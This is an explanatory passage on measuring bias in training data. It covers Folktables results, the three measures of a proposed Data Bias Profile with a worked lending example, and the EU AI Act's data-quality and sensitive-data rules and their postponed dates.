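Ding and colleagues built the Folktables datasets to replace Adult. The data come from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million households receive each year and must answer by law. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving home and commuting, for every state from 2014 to 2018.

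More data did not shrink the racial gap. In the rebuilt 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. With data on about 1.6 million people from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. This is weaker evidence about social progress than it looks, because the threshold for a high earner was $50,000 in both tests, and incomes above that were much more common in 2018.

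The effect of equalising selection rates also varied by state. It reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and nearly 5 in others, and a model that met the standard in one state could fail it in another. Ceccon and colleagues used only Folktables' employment task and kept 1% of the records, so their flat result may not hold for the income task or for a particular state.

### Measuring bias without clean data

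A company usually has no clean copy of its data to test on. Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that need only the data at hand, and call the set a Data Bias Profile.

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's.
- **Separation difference** looks for label bias by comparing how well a model ranks people. One part is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The other is the chance that the model ranks an advantaged person with a favourable label above a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable one, minus the same chance with the groups swapped. The measure is the average of the two parts.
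- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a model that guesses group membership from the other features.

When the researchers added one kind of bias, the matching measure rose and the others stayed fairly flat. The main exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference hardly changed when they flipped labels. The researchers could compare each measure with its value before they added bias, but a company sees only a single number, and the paper gives no threshold for how high is too high.

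The numbers can also be high when there is little harm. Folktables has a representation difference of 0.78, yet removing the smaller group had no effect. A patient's sex can be identified almost perfectly from the X-rays, but the gap was only 0.01 before the labels were deliberately altered.

A deeper problem with separation difference is that it can't distinguish unfair records from a real difference between groups. In the made-up bank with 100 male and 100 female borrowers, the model has an AUC of 0.80 for men and 0.72 for women, counting ties as half. It ranks men who repaid above women who defaulted 87% of the time, and women who repaid above men who defaulted 65% of the time. The gaps are 0.08 and 0.22, and the separation difference is their average, 0.15. It would be 0.15 whether women really repaid less often or clerks recorded them unfairly. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that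 it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about unequal groups.

The profile is most useful for choosing what to investigate. High proxy strength, for example, means that label errors could do a lot of damage, so the labels are worth an outside check. Removing the most revealing feature greatly reduced the gap for unmarried people in Adult but had almost no effect in Folktables, as the profiles had suggested. The measures do not cover omitted variables or errors in features, which the researchers leave to future work.

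### What the EU's data rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets data rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for and take measures against biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

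These duties cover much more than the number of people in each group. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, so a hospital should have to explain why spending can serve as a proxy for need. They must also identify gaps in the data, which could include a missing variable such as treatment. Recital 67, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also applies the quality criteria to labels.

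Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European privacy law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the AI Act's earlier exception with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

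The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. A public body could therefore lawfully check a biased tool for scoring licence applications, but Article 4a does not require the check if the tool is not high-risk.

The data rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

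The Act also gives no number for "sufficiently representative" and no test for a biased label. Technical standards may fill part of this gap. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page describes a draft European standard on measuring and treating bias, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as under development. A second draft, on dataset quality, would define ways to measure representativeness, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Representativeness is the easiest of these to measure, since a developer can compare a dataset with a census.
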